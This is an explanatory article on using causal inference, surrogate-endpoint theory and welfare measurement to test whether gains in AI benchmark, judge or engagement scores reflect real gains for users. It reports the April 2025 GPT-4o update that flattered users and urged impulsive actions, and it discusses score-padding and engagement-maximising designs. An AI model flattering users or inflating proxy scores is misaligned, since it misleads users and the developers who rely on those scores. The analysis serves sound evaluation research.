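# Causal inference for testing whether an AI system's score gains are real welfare gains

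## What makes a score gain a real gain?

Developers use scores to train and choose AI systems. A score may be a benchmark result, a click rate, a star rating, a grade from an AI judge (a language model that grades AI outputs) or a prediction from a reward model, which learns from people's past choices to estimate how much they would like an answer. These scores stand in for outcomes that take longer or cost more to observe, such as whether a patient gets better, a student learns or a customer's problem goes away. So when a change to a system raises its score, the developer still has to find out whether users are better off. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an action changes, has methods for this, many borrowed from medicine and economics.

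The score, S, is the measured proxy, and the outcome, Y, is whatever the developer wants S to track. An update, which statisticians would call the treatment, is a system change whose effects on S and Y are in question.

An update's effect on scores can differ from its effect on users' welfare. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its offline evaluations, which it treats as a proxy for usefulness, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test (a comparison of two versions on live users) seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the favorable results and finished the rollout on 25 April, but began to withdraw the update on 28 April because the answers flattered users, validated their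 doubts and urged impulsive actions. The account shows that the scores missed something OpenAI cared about, but it includes no measurement of how users fared under either version, so the size of any harm is unknown.

### The causal vocabulary

Most of the terms come from the potential outcomes tradition, which owes most to the statistician Donald Rubin, and the causal diagram tradition, which owes most to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (Imbens, 2019) compares the two.

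A bank customer asks a support assistant where her new card is. She has two **potential outcomes**. Y(1) is what happens to her problem if the updated assistant answers, and Y(0) is what happens if the old one does. The effect of the update on her is Y(1) − Y(0). She talks to only one version, so we can observe only one of the two outcomes.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines the utility of an AI system as a person's capability after using it minus a reference level, which may be either the person's capability beforehand or what the person could do unassisted at the same later date. The two reference levels are not interchangeable when estimating a causal effect. A pupil who uses an AI tutor from September to June would have learned something in those months anyway, and a before-and-after comparison wrongly counts that learning as part of the tutor's effect.

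Since individual effects are out of reach, researchers usually estimate the **average treatment effect**,

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

where E is the average over a population. Suppose a coding assistant saves three programmers ten minutes each and costs a fourth twenty. The average effect is (10 + 10 + 10 − 20) / 4 = 2.5 minutes saved, which is a gain on average and no comfort to the fourth.

**Randomisation** makes τ estimable. If a company that sells a writing app gives each user the old or new version by coin toss, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, and the difference between their mean outcomes is an unbiased estimate of τ. But the estimate can be imprecise. If 62% of 1,000 users with the new version finish their letter, against 60% of 1,000 with the old, the standard error of that two-point difference is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000), or about 2.2 points,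 so the data fit anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6. With 20,000 users in each group, the standard error falls to about half a point. Much of the appeal of scores is that a developer can rerun an offline evaluation on thousands of test prompts in an afternoon.

The calculation also assumes no interference, meaning that one user's version does not affect another user's outcome. Two colleagues who edit the same document with different versions of the app would break that assumption. Randomisation also lets the experimenter estimate effects only on the outcomes they record. OpenAI's A/B tests recorded thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which are all scores themselves.

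Without randomisation, the usual problem is a **confounder**, a common cause of two variables that makes them move together even though neither affects the other. Suppose users can choose whether to switch to the new version. Of 1,000 experienced users, who finish 80% of their tasks with either version, 800 switch. Of 1,000 novices, who finish 50% with either version, 200 switch. Switchers then finish 74% of their tasks and the rest finish 56%, an 18-point gap even though the update has no effect. Comparing switchers with non-switchers of the same experience level removes the gap, but the analyst can do this only because experience was recorded. If the confounder had not been measured, the gap would remain.

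A **mediator** is a variable through which a cause has part of its effect. If an update to an AI tutor leads pupils to attempt more exercises, and the practice raises their exam marks, the number of exercises is a mediator. Adjusting for it as if it were a confounder would be a mistake here, because that would remove from the estimate part of the benefit the developer wants to count.

A **causal diagram** records such assumptions as arrows. In the tutor example, one arrow runs from the update to the exercises and another from the exercises to the exam mark. If the explanations have also become clearer, a third runs directly from the update to the mark. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it rules out a direct effect. Imbens remarks that it is easy to argue that a link exists and hard to convince an audience that one does not.

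### Agreement across answers, models and updates

A developer who says that a score is valid may mean that score and outcome agree across answers, that they agree across models, or that an update which raises one raises the other. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) separates these claims, along with a fourth about individual users within a single experiment. It notes that standard validation usually targets answers or models, while the decision to release an update depends on agreement across updates.

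Agreement across answers is the easiest to check. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) checked it at the bank Nubank in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*. Three analysts labelled conversations with a card-delivery assistant, and the majority label counted as correct. After automated tuning of their instructions, four judges matched that label in 73% to 89% of held-out cases. With its original hand-written instructions, one of the four had matched it in only 69% of cases, when always giving the most common label would have matched it in 78%. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a constant guess would score.

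Even an accurate judge can get the direction of an update's effect wrong. In a calculation by Schultzberg, a judge passes 90% of good answers and fails 95% of bad ones. An update raises the true share of good answers from 63% to 65%, but also changes their style a little, so the judge now passes only 87% of the good ones. The pass rate was 0.90 × 0.63 + 0.05 × 0.37 = 58.55% before the update and is 0.87 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 58.30% after it. The measured score therefore falls by a quarter of a point although the true share of good answers rose by two points. A larger test set would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

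Agreement across models means that a benchmark ranks systems in roughly the same order as people's judgements would. A confounder often explains this agreement. Models built with more computing power and better data tend to be better both at solving mathematics problems and at writing tax advice, but it doesn't follow that further training on mathematics problems will improve the tax advice. A high score doesn't guarantee good results either. Mondal and Bhardwaj collect 28 deployment cases (25 according to a later passage) in which strong scores went with poor results, including a widely used sepsis-warning model that missed 67% of sepsis cases despite good internal validation. They gathered these cases to illustrate the gap between scores and results, so the collection can't show how common that gap is. Most of the cases also compare the level of a score with the level of an outcome, which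 provides little evidence about what happens when an update changes the score.

Testing agreement across updates requires several updates and the effect of each on both S and Y. Gupta and colleagues plotted a baseline and ten later versions of the card-delivery assistant. The two versions that cut the judges' failure rate most, by roughly 20 to 25 points, gained about 37 points on a customer-satisfaction measure, and one that barely changed the failure rate barely changed satisfaction. This is the right kind of evidence, but the company was evaluating its own product and had used the same judges to drop unpromising versions before they reached customers. Much of the improvement also came from new abilities, such as reissuing a lost card without a human, which would please both customers and judges. It is less clear whether a change in wording alone would move S and Y together.

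A judge can be accurate without skill if it always makes the same guess. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) is about AI judges that predict which of two web page designs will win an A/B test. In published catalogues of these tests, the changed page usually wins, so a judge that always picks it is 75% to 85% accurate but useless to anyone deciding what to release.

Scores can also miss real gains. *SkillChain* (2026), a paper on an image-based shopping assistant, describes an update that led to almost no improvement in an AI judge's scores for one category of request, although human raters who compared answers blind strongly preferred the new version. The category had only 60 test queries, and raters' preferences are indirect evidence of benefit to shoppers. But a developer who relied on the judge alone could have discarded a good change.

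### A score as a measurement and a score as a cause

A blood pressure reading measures a cause of strokes, so a drug that lowers the pressure acts on something between treatment and illness. An AI system's answer affects the user, and a judge separately scores that answer, so the score does not lie between the answer and its effect on the user. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) draw S and Y as parallel measurements of the same response and state that the judge's score is a surrogate measurement, not a mediator. Changing a stored grade from 6 to 9 would not change the answer the user read or make the user better off.

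Some scores are on the causal path to welfare. The number of exercises a pupil completes is a score if the developer tracks it, and doing the exercises is also how the pupil learns. A judge's grade also becomes a cause when a product drafts several answers and shows the one with the highest grade, because the grade then determines what the user reads.

In Pearl's notation, P(Y | S = 9) describes the outcomes of users whose answers happened to get a 9, while P(Y | do(S = 9)) describes what would follow if somebody set the score to 9. Pearl and Imbens disagree about when the second expression is meaningful. Pearl allows it for any variable. He considers the effect of obesity on mortality well defined as the result of a virtual intervention that changes weight and leaves everything else alone. Imbens finds this unsatisfactory because diet, exercise and surgery may have different effects, and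 a policymaker has to choose among them. For a judge's score, Pearl's virtual intervention amounts to the engineer's edit, which has an effect of exactly zero. A developer wants to know the effects of updates, which raise the score by changing the answers. Different changes can have different effects, so Imbens's insistence on naming the intervention is more useful here.

A single score may also summarise several things. A grade for "helpfulness" might combine accuracy, tone and completeness. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) criticises the common presumption that whatever underlies a psychological or social measure and has causal effects is one-dimensional. If accuracy helps a user but a warm tone doesn't, two updates that raise the helpfulness grade equally can benefit that user by quite different amounts.

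### An example with quality and padding

An invented example makes the difference concrete. Each answer has a quality Q and an amount of padding L, text that lengthens the answer without adding anything. Let

S = Q + 0.5L and Y = Q − 0.2L.

Quality raises both the judge's score and the user's outcome. Each unit of padding raises the score by half a point but lowers the outcome by a fifth of a point, for example because the answer takes longer to read. These numbers are made up, but Landesberg and Narayan report that AI judges often favour longer answers whatever their quality. Three updates change the answers as follows.

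| Update | Change in Q | Change in L | Change in S | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: better and longer answers | +1 | +4 | +3 | +0.2 |
| B: longer answers only | 0 | +4 | +2 | −0.8 |
| C: better answers only | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

For update A, the sums are 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2. In the diagram, arrows run from the update to Q and L, and from each of these to both S and Y, but no arrow runs from S to Y. Quality and padding mediate the update's effect, and the score is a by-product of the two.

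In the simplest sense, a score gain is real when the update that produced it also raises Y on average. A and C are therefore real gains, and B is not. B is an example of the surrogate paradox, in which an update raises a score that is positively related to the outcome but lowers the outcome itself. The size of the effect also matters. The updates rank A, B, C by score but C, A, B by outcome, so a developer who releases the top scorer, A, gets a fifth of the benefit that C would have given. The ratio of outcome change to score gain also varies between updates. Each point of score gain comes with an outcome gain of about 0.07 points under A, a loss of 0.4 points under B and a gain of one point under C.

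A developer who could observe Q, L and Y could work out by arithmetic whether a score gain is a real gain. Real developers observe S and perhaps the length of the answers, but they observe Y only rarely or late. Each of the main methods for working with this limited information addresses a different question.

| Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Surrogate-endpoint theory | Under what conditions does a higher score guarantee a better outcome? |
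| Mediation analysis | How much of the score gain came through length or style, and how much through quality? |
| Instrumental variables | Does raising what the score measures improve the outcome, even when unmeasured confounders affect both? |
| Surrogate index | What long-run effect do several short-run measures together predict? |
| Calibrated AI judge | What average outcome do a system's judge scores imply, given a small sample of expensive labels? |
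| Comparison across past experiments | Have earlier updates that raised the score also raised the outcome? |
| Randomised trial that measures both | What did this update do to the score, and what did it do to the outcome? |

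## Why can a score that tracks the outcome rise while the outcome falls?

Medical researchers faced this problem decades before AI developers did. They often cannot wait to see whether a drug prevents deaths, so they measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. They call this substitute a **surrogate endpoint** and the outcome it replaces the true endpoint. In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) report that between 17% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as the primary outcome, depending on the disease and on what counts as a surrogate.

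### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra beats from the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs also prevented deaths. Its patients had at least six extra beats an hour and had survived a heart attack six days to two years earlier, according to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*.

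The investigators first tried the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine on each patient. They then randomly assigned only the patients whose extra heartbeats a drug had suppressed to receive either drug or placebo. *Preliminary report* (1989) states that 1,727 of 2,309 recruits had reached that stage by March 1989. The treatment could therefore improve the surrogate in everyone compared. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), against 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%), and the investigators stopped giving both drugs. Journal Watch (1991) summarises the final count, in which 63 of 755 treated patients and 26 of 743 on placebo had died, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts that a second trial, of moricizine, also ended early because of excess deaths, although the drug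 did suppress the extra beats.

Some cardiologists think their colleagues drew too broad a lesson from CAST. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the deaths in the trial to scarred heart muscle and poor blood supply, and criticizes guidelines for extending the warning to other drugs and heart conditions without relevant data. CAST is strong evidence that the surrogate failed for these drugs in these patients, but much weaker evidence about other patients.

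### Prentice's criteria

A few months before the first CAST results appeared, Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measure is a surrogate if a test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true endpoint. Let Z be 1 for people who get the treatment (or the update) and 0 for everyone else. Prentice worked with death rates over time, but for a single outcome his two main criteria amount to

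P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S) and P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y).

The first criterion is that once we know a person's surrogate value (S), knowing which treatment they had doesn't help us predict their outcome (Y). The second is that S carries some information about Y. If both hold and the treatment doesn't change the distribution of S, it doesn't change the distribution of Y either. To infer a change in Y from a change in S, we must also assume that the changes in S don't cancel out in their effect on average risk. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* (Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) describes a common four-part version, which adds that the treatment must have a significant effect on S and on Y. Molenberghs (2002) points out that the criteria match Prentice's definition exactly only when the endpoints are binary.

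The first criterion is hard to meet. Prentice considered counting diagnoses of advanced breast cancer instead of breast cancer deaths in screening trials. The "advanced" category would have to be broad enough that cancers outside it carried almost no risk of death, but narrow enough that women inside it had the same risk whether or not they had been screened. Similarly, for a company's "resolved" label on support conversations to meet the criterion, customers with resolved conversations must fare equally well under both versions of the assistant, and so must customers with unresolved ones.

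Meeting the criteria does not establish that the surrogate causes the outcome. Suppose an AI judge's score records quality perfectly and only quality matters to users, so S = Q and Y = Q. Both criteria hold, but editing the stored scores would not help anyone. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, note that even when treatment is randomised, confounders can still link surrogate and outcome, because people's surrogate values arise after treatment. Treated and untreated people with the same surrogate value may therefore differ in other ways. If a favourable difference between the groups cancelled out a harmful effect of the treatment, the data would satisfy the first criterion by accident.

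### Three routes to the paradox

*Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007) named the surrogate paradox and showed that it can occur even when a surrogate meets Prentice's criteria or either of two other definitions based on causal effects. *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) traced the paradox to three sources, and a small linear model shows all three.

Take an AI tutor whose developer counts the exercises each pupil completes in a week (S) and wants to raise exam marks (Y). For a given pupil, let *a* be the number of exercises that an update adds, *b* the marks that each extra exercise is worth, and *d* the marks that the update adds or removes in any other way. The pupil's mark changes by d + ab. Averaged over pupils, the change is

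E[d] + E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b).

The covariance, Cov(a, b), is negative when the update adds exercises mostly for pupils who gain little from them. A developer who knows only that the update adds exercises and that pupils who do more exercises get better marks can at best estimate the middle term.

The update may affect the outcome through a path that bypasses the surrogate, which makes *d* nonzero. Suppose it adds two exercises a week, each worth half a mark, but also shortens the tutor's explanations, which takes three marks off every pupil's result. The number of exercises rises, but marks change by 2 × 0.5 − 3 = −2. CAST looks like such a case because most of the excess deaths were from arrhythmia, and earlier safety data had linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances. A bypass can also harm a minority while the averages look good. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes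 a case in which the treatment harms some people even though it worsens nobody's surrogate and a better surrogate hurts nobody.

The developer may also get *b* wrong because a confounder affects both the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose that motivated pupils complete ten exercises a week and score 70, while the others complete four and score 55. Each exercise seems to be worth 15 / 6 = 2.5 marks. But suppose that the exercises are repetitive and each one lowers a pupil's score by half a mark, because it takes time away from reading. Motivated pupils do better only because they read more carefully. Based on the association, an update that adds two exercises a week should raise scores by five marks, but it actually lowers them by one. Randomly assigning pupils to versions would balance motivation between the versions, but pupils who do many exercises would still tend to be more motivated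 than those who do few.

The paradox can arise in a third way, even when there is no bypass and no mistake about the average value of an exercise. Half the pupils already know the material. The update leads them to do three more exercises a week, and each one lowers their result by half a mark because it replaces harder work. The other half are struggling and would gain 1.5 marks from each exercise, but they dislike the new version and do one fewer a week.

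| Pupils | Change in exercises | Marks per exercise | Change in marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half who know the material | +3 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Half who are struggling | −1 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Average | +1 | +0.5 | −1.5 |

Multiplying the two averages predicts a gain of half a mark. Adding the covariance of −2 gives the actual average change, 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 marks, and every pupil loses that amount. The developer could know both averages exactly and still wrongly predict a gain.

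*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) repeats an invented example with the same structure, about antiarrhythmic drugs. The drug affects survival only by changing heart rhythm, and patients belong to two groups that doctors cannot tell apart.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 30% | 70% |
| Normal rhythm without the drug | 98% | 2% |
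| Normal rhythm with the drug | 79% | 99% |
| Survival if rhythm is abnormal | 0% | 98% |
| Survival if rhythm is normal | 98% | 99% |

On average, the drug raises the share of patients with a normal rhythm by 62 points, and a normal rhythm raises survival by 30 points. Yet the drug lowers survival by 4.9 points, because it corrects the rhythm of patients who hardly need a normal one and disturbs the rhythm of patients whose survival depends on it. Yin and colleagues attribute this to an unmeasured confounder, the patient's group. More exactly, survival falls because the group determines both how the drug affects the rhythm and how much the rhythm affects survival. In the linear model above, a confounder that changed neither *a* nor *b* would leave the covariance at zero.

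Prentice's first criterion fails badly here, even though the drug affects survival only through the surrogate. Among patients with an abnormal rhythm, 97% survive without the drug and only 10% survive with it. This gap arises because the drug changes which patients have an abnormal rhythm, not because it is directly toxic. Nearly all of these patients come from the second group without the drug, while nine in ten come from the first group with it.

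### Why correlation is no protection

Developers often defend a score by its correlation with the outcome. In the earlier example of quality and padding, S = Q + 0.5L and Y = Q − 0.2L. Suppose that quality and padding vary independently across the old system's answers, with variances of 4 and 1. Then

- Var(S) = 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 4.25
- Var(Y) = 4 + 0.04 × 1 = 4.04
- Cov(S, Y) = 4 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 3.9

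and the correlation is 3.9 / √(4.25 × 4.04) = 0.94. Few validation studies would find fault with a score like that. A regression of outcome on score has a slope of 3.9 / 4.25, or about 0.92, so the two-point score gain from update B, which only adds padding, predicts an outcome gain of 1.84. The true effect is a loss of 0.8.

The correlation is high because quality varies a lot among existing answers and padding varies little. Update B adds the same four units of padding to every answer, so the correlation stays at 0.94, and a developer who recomputed it after release would see nothing wrong. If every old answer had the same amount of padding, score and outcome would correlate perfectly, but update B would do just as much harm.

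A developer with outcomes for both versions could detect the problem using Prentice's first criterion. If Q and L follow normal distributions, answers from update B have outcomes about 2.6 points worse than old answers with the same score. For update C, which improves quality alone, the difference is less than 0.1. The score is therefore close to a valid surrogate for update C but useless as one for update B. This fits Prentice's view that a surrogate is always a surrogate for particular treatments. He suggested that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate when comparing drugs that lower it, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

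### Conditions that rule the paradox out

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions that together exclude the paradox. Applied to an update, they require that

1. within each version, higher scores go with better outcomes;
2. for every threshold, at least as large a share of users scores above it with the new version as with the old;
3. at any given score, users of the new version fare at least as well as users of the old one.

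The first two conditions ensure that if users of the old version had the new version's scores, their average outcome would be no worse. The third ensures that then replacing their outcomes at each score with those of the new version's users would not make the average worse either.

The second condition requires more than a higher average. Suppose a judge gives every answer from the old version a 5, while half the new version's answers get a 2 and half get a 10. The average grade rises from 5 to 6. If answers graded 2, 5 and 10 solve the user's problem 10%, 50% and 60% of the time, whichever version wrote them, the share of problems solved falls from 50% to 35%. This example meets Prentice's two criteria and the first and third conditions.

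The third condition is hard to check in practice because it requires outcomes from users of the new version, which the developer hoped to do without. Yin and colleagues give a test that avoids this need when the surrogate and outcome are both binary. It uses outcomes under the old treatment, surrogate values under both treatments, and an estimate from elsewhere of the surrogate's average causal effect on the outcome. If the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, ruling out the paradox requires that effect to exceed a threshold, not just to be positive. In the antiarrhythmic example, the threshold is 0.37, the sum of the share of treated patients with an abnormal rhythm (0.07) and the share of untreated patients who have a normal rhythm and survive (0.30). The rhythm's actual effect on survival is 0.30, so the test correctly does not rule out the paradox. The test doesn't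 help with a stored judge's grade, because the grade has no causal effect on the user.

When data cannot settle the question, researchers have to rely on informed judgement. VanderWeele proposed asking whether each of the three sources of the paradox might be present for a prospective surrogate. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists his questions and suggests having more confidence in the surrogate if the answer to all three is "probably not", but acknowledges that this assessment is subjective.

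### Principal stratification

Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a rival definition in 2002. They objected to comparing treated and untreated people with the same observed surrogate value, since the treatment may have changed who has that value. **Principal stratification** instead groups people by two potential values of the surrogate, S(0) under the old treatment and S(1) under the new. A person's pair of values doesn't depend on which treatment they receive, so the comparison within each group is still randomised. The method also doesn't rely on the idea of setting the surrogate to a chosen value, which critics of the mediation approach find implausible for many biological measures.

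*Hard, harder, hardest* (Wolfson and Henn, 2014) gives two conditions for a good surrogate on this view. Under average causal necessity, the treatment has no average effect on the outcome among people whose surrogate it would not change. Under average causal sufficiency, the treatment has some effect among people whose surrogate it would change by more than a certain amount. The padding example violates the first condition, because an update that removed two units of quality and added four of padding would leave every score unchanged and lower the outcome by 2.8.

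As with any potential outcomes, researchers see each user's score under only one of the two versions. Suppose that 40% of users get a high score with the old version and 60% with the new. The update may have raised the scores of 20% of users and lowered nobody's, or it may have raised 60% and lowered 40%. Both patterns produce the same data, however many users take part. If we assume that the update lowers nobody's score, it must raise the scores of 20% of users, who make up a third of the high scorers on the new version. The other two thirds would have scored high anyway, and researchers cannot tell from the scores alone which users improved.

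Wolfson and Henn discuss other assumptions that help. One is that every untreated patient has the same surrogate value. This is true in some trials, such as when the surrogate is the blood level of a substance that only the drug produces, so untreated patients all have a level of zero. It would also be true if the surrogate were use of a feature that the old version of an app lacks. Researchers then know both surrogate values for every treated person, but not the value each untreated person would have had with treatment, so they still cannot fully estimate the treatment's effect in each group.

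The problem can be milder for AI judges, because a developer can run both versions on the same logged request and grade both answers, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. If the two versions get equal grades on some requests, but users in an A/B test fare differently on those requests depending on the version, causal necessity is in doubt. This test works best for single answers, because in a long conversation the user's later messages depend on the earlier replies. A model that samples its answers at random may also get a different grade on a second run.

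A surrogate that meets the principal definition may still be of little use. Yin and colleagues cite counterexamples by Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, including one surrogate that meets the definition but predicts nothing and another that reliably predicts treatment effects but doesn't meet it.

### Surrogates that are useful anyway

Surrogates are still useful because they allow smaller and shorter trials, and some have good evidence behind them. Yin and colleagues cite an estimate that high blood pressure accounts for about 54% of strokes worldwide, and say that regulators in many countries may approve hypertension drugs because they lower blood pressure. They also cite a case-control study in which one class of these drugs, calcium channel blockers, seemed to be associated with more heart attacks. Although observational, that finding is a reason to check each new class of drug even when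 the surrogate has a good record.

Wolfson and Henn observe that surrogates have worked better in some areas of medicine than in others, and argue that this is partly because the necessary assumptions are more plausible in some areas. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues report that VanderWeele thought the most effective check was to compare effects on the surrogate and the outcome across many trials.

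Health authorities can use surrogates without simply trusting them. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) quotes guidance from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on which treatments to fund. The institute requires companies that rely on a surrogate to provide evidence of its link to the final outcome and to explore how uncertain that link is. The paper also recommends more use of conditional approvals, in which patients get a drug based on surrogate evidence and a later trial checks outcomes that matter to them. An AI developer could similarly release an update to a random half of users based on its score and keep the other half on the old version until the outcomes have been measured.

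## What can stand for a user's welfare when welfare is not observed?

A developer who wants to rule out the surrogate paradox has to measure the outcome at some point. In a heart trial the outcome is often death, which doctors can record without much dispute. People who use an AI system usually want something vaguer, such as less worry or a sensible decision about a job. Developers can measure such outcomes in several ways, each of which depends on an assumption that an update to the system could make false.

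| Measure | What it assumes | A change that could raise it without helping users |
|---|---|---|
| Choices, such as clicks, time spent and return visits | People choose what is best for them | Ending every answer with a teasing question |
| Stated satisfaction, such as thumbs up and star ratings | Users can judge an answer at the moment they rate it | Flattery |
| Reported well-being, such as answers about mood or life satisfaction | People can sum up their lives on a scale, and use the scale the same way with either version | Coaching users to describe their lives more cheerfully |
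| Willingness to pay, or the payment people want for giving up access | People know what life without the product would be like | Making saved work hard to move elsewhere |
| Objective results, such as health or skill that remains without the AI | The test covers what users care about | Drilling pupils on the test's own questions |

Objective results are the hardest measure to raise by pleasing people, but they are also the narrowest. A pupil may write better essays with an AI tutor and learn nothing, so a fair test of learning has the pupil work without the tutor, as some trials of AI tutoring do. But a programmer who only wants a working script may not care whether she could have written it alone, and her assistant would score badly on the same test for not teaching her a skill she didn't want. Someone has to decide which results matter, and economists have generally preferred to leave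 that decision to the person whose welfare is being measured.

### The economists' case for choices

Bernheim and Taubinsky describe the standard assumption, known as **revealed preference**, that people always choose what is best for them and aren't swayed by seemingly unimportant details of presentation. In 2016 Bernheim set out three premises behind this approach: each of us is the best judge of our own well-being, our judgements come from coherent and stable preferences, and those preferences guide our choices. Suppose a policy leads Norma to eat a salad instead of a sandwich. An economist who accepts the premises can judge whether the change made her better off by finding out which one she would choose, without debating what makes a good lunch.

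Bernheim gives two reasons for deferring to Norma. It is her life, and only she knows how she feels. Behavioural economists have documented many choices that people seem to get wrong, but Bernheim argues that these errors concern means rather than ends. In his example, Norma picks a yellow box because she remembers it as holding bananas. It holds pears, and she would have preferred the apples in the red box. Her mistake is about what the boxes contain, so it gives no reason to doubt her preferences among fruits.

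A user who picks the more flattering of two AI assistants may be making the same kind of mistake, but his clicks don't show whether he is. If he takes its praise of his business plan for an honest assessment, he has misjudged what he is choosing, and his choice is weak evidence about his welfare. If he knows the praise is flattery and enjoys it anyway, Bernheim's argument gives no grounds for overruling him.

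Bernheim gives up the second premise, that stable preferences lie behind our judgements. A person may be worried about money, pleased with a glass of wine and irritated by a mosquito bite without having any overall feeling of well-being. On this view, people combine such feelings only when a choice or a survey question requires it, and the weights they use depend on the circumstances. Neither clicks nor surveys can then recover a true total, because there isn't one. Bernheim accepts partial answers instead. If someone would pay anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on how the seller presents it, and understands the offer each time, then owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to her. He still bases his measure of welfare on choices, and uses survey answers to help predict what people would choose if they understood their options.

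Choices and ratings also don't measure how well off the user would have been with an alternative. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) consider an app that sends someone across town to a popular restaurant. Suppose the meal adds 8 units to her welfare and the journey subtracts 5, for a net benefit of 3. A nearby café would have added 6 and the trip there would have subtracted 1, for a net benefit of 5. She may sincerely give the restaurant five stars even though she is 2 units worse off than she would have been at the café. Uğurel and Yabe call this shortfall regret, and propose that the app make no recommendation when the expected regret is too large. Their formula sets a demanding standard because it compares the recommendation with the best activity available, and she might not have found the café by herself. They test the idea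 only on simulated travellers, since nobody can observe what a real person would have experienced without the recommendation.

### When impulse keeps people using a product

People sometimes know what they are getting and still choose something they would rather not choose. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may have been hoping that the host would move the bowl out of reach.

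In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side. Four numbers describe the situation:

- *v* is the average value of an item, such as a post or video, to the considered side.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in that time.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the considered side still has something to gain from continuing.
- *p* is the chance that an item draws the impulsive side straight into the next one, which the model calls moreishness.

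On average the considered side benefits from 1/(1 − q) items, each worth v − W. Impulse then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W. Therefore

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The considered side foresees all this and stays away if the utility would be negative. The following invented cases set W to 1.

| Content | q | p | v | Session length | Utility |
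|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.50 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Slower to get to the point | 0.90 | 0 | 1.8 | 10 | 8 |

The second and third rows have the same session length, so an A/B test that records only length cannot distinguish a change that helps users from one that harms them. The last row does not involve impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough, and an assistant that spreads its answer over ten messages would have a similar effect. They prove that when maximising session length leads a platform away from the content that is best for users, the content it picks either is more moreish or holds users' interest for longer while giving them less value per item.

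If the platform raises only *p*, starting from the original content, sessions get longer until *p* reaches 10/11. At that point the user consumes 15 items and gets no net benefit, and with any further increase the user quits. The platform sees steady growth and then a sudden departure that it couldn't have predicted from session lengths. Longer sessions are a good guide to welfare when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value per item, but the platform can't check either condition from session lengths.

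Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform could survey people about how long they had wanted to stay. In the "harder to put down" row, people wanted 5 items and consumed 6, and the platform can infer *p* from the difference. Reducing regretted time to zero would be a poor goal, though, because people who never visit also have no regretted time.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model is theoretical and uses no field data. It counts only the utility of a user's considered side, which they present as a perspective they adopt. Bernheim is sceptical of "multiple selves" models and of the idea that one set of preferences is the true one. A man who spends an hour joking with a chatbot after work may later wish he had read a book, and it isn't obvious that his later judgement should override his earlier one.

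### Inferring value from one trusted signal

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried to infer value from behaviour on Twitter without surveying anyone. They treated value as a hidden variable V, which is 1 if the user values a notification and 0 if not, and treated clicks, replies and shares as noisy signs of V. The method also needs an **anchor**, a reaction whose relation to value the designer claims to know. They chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

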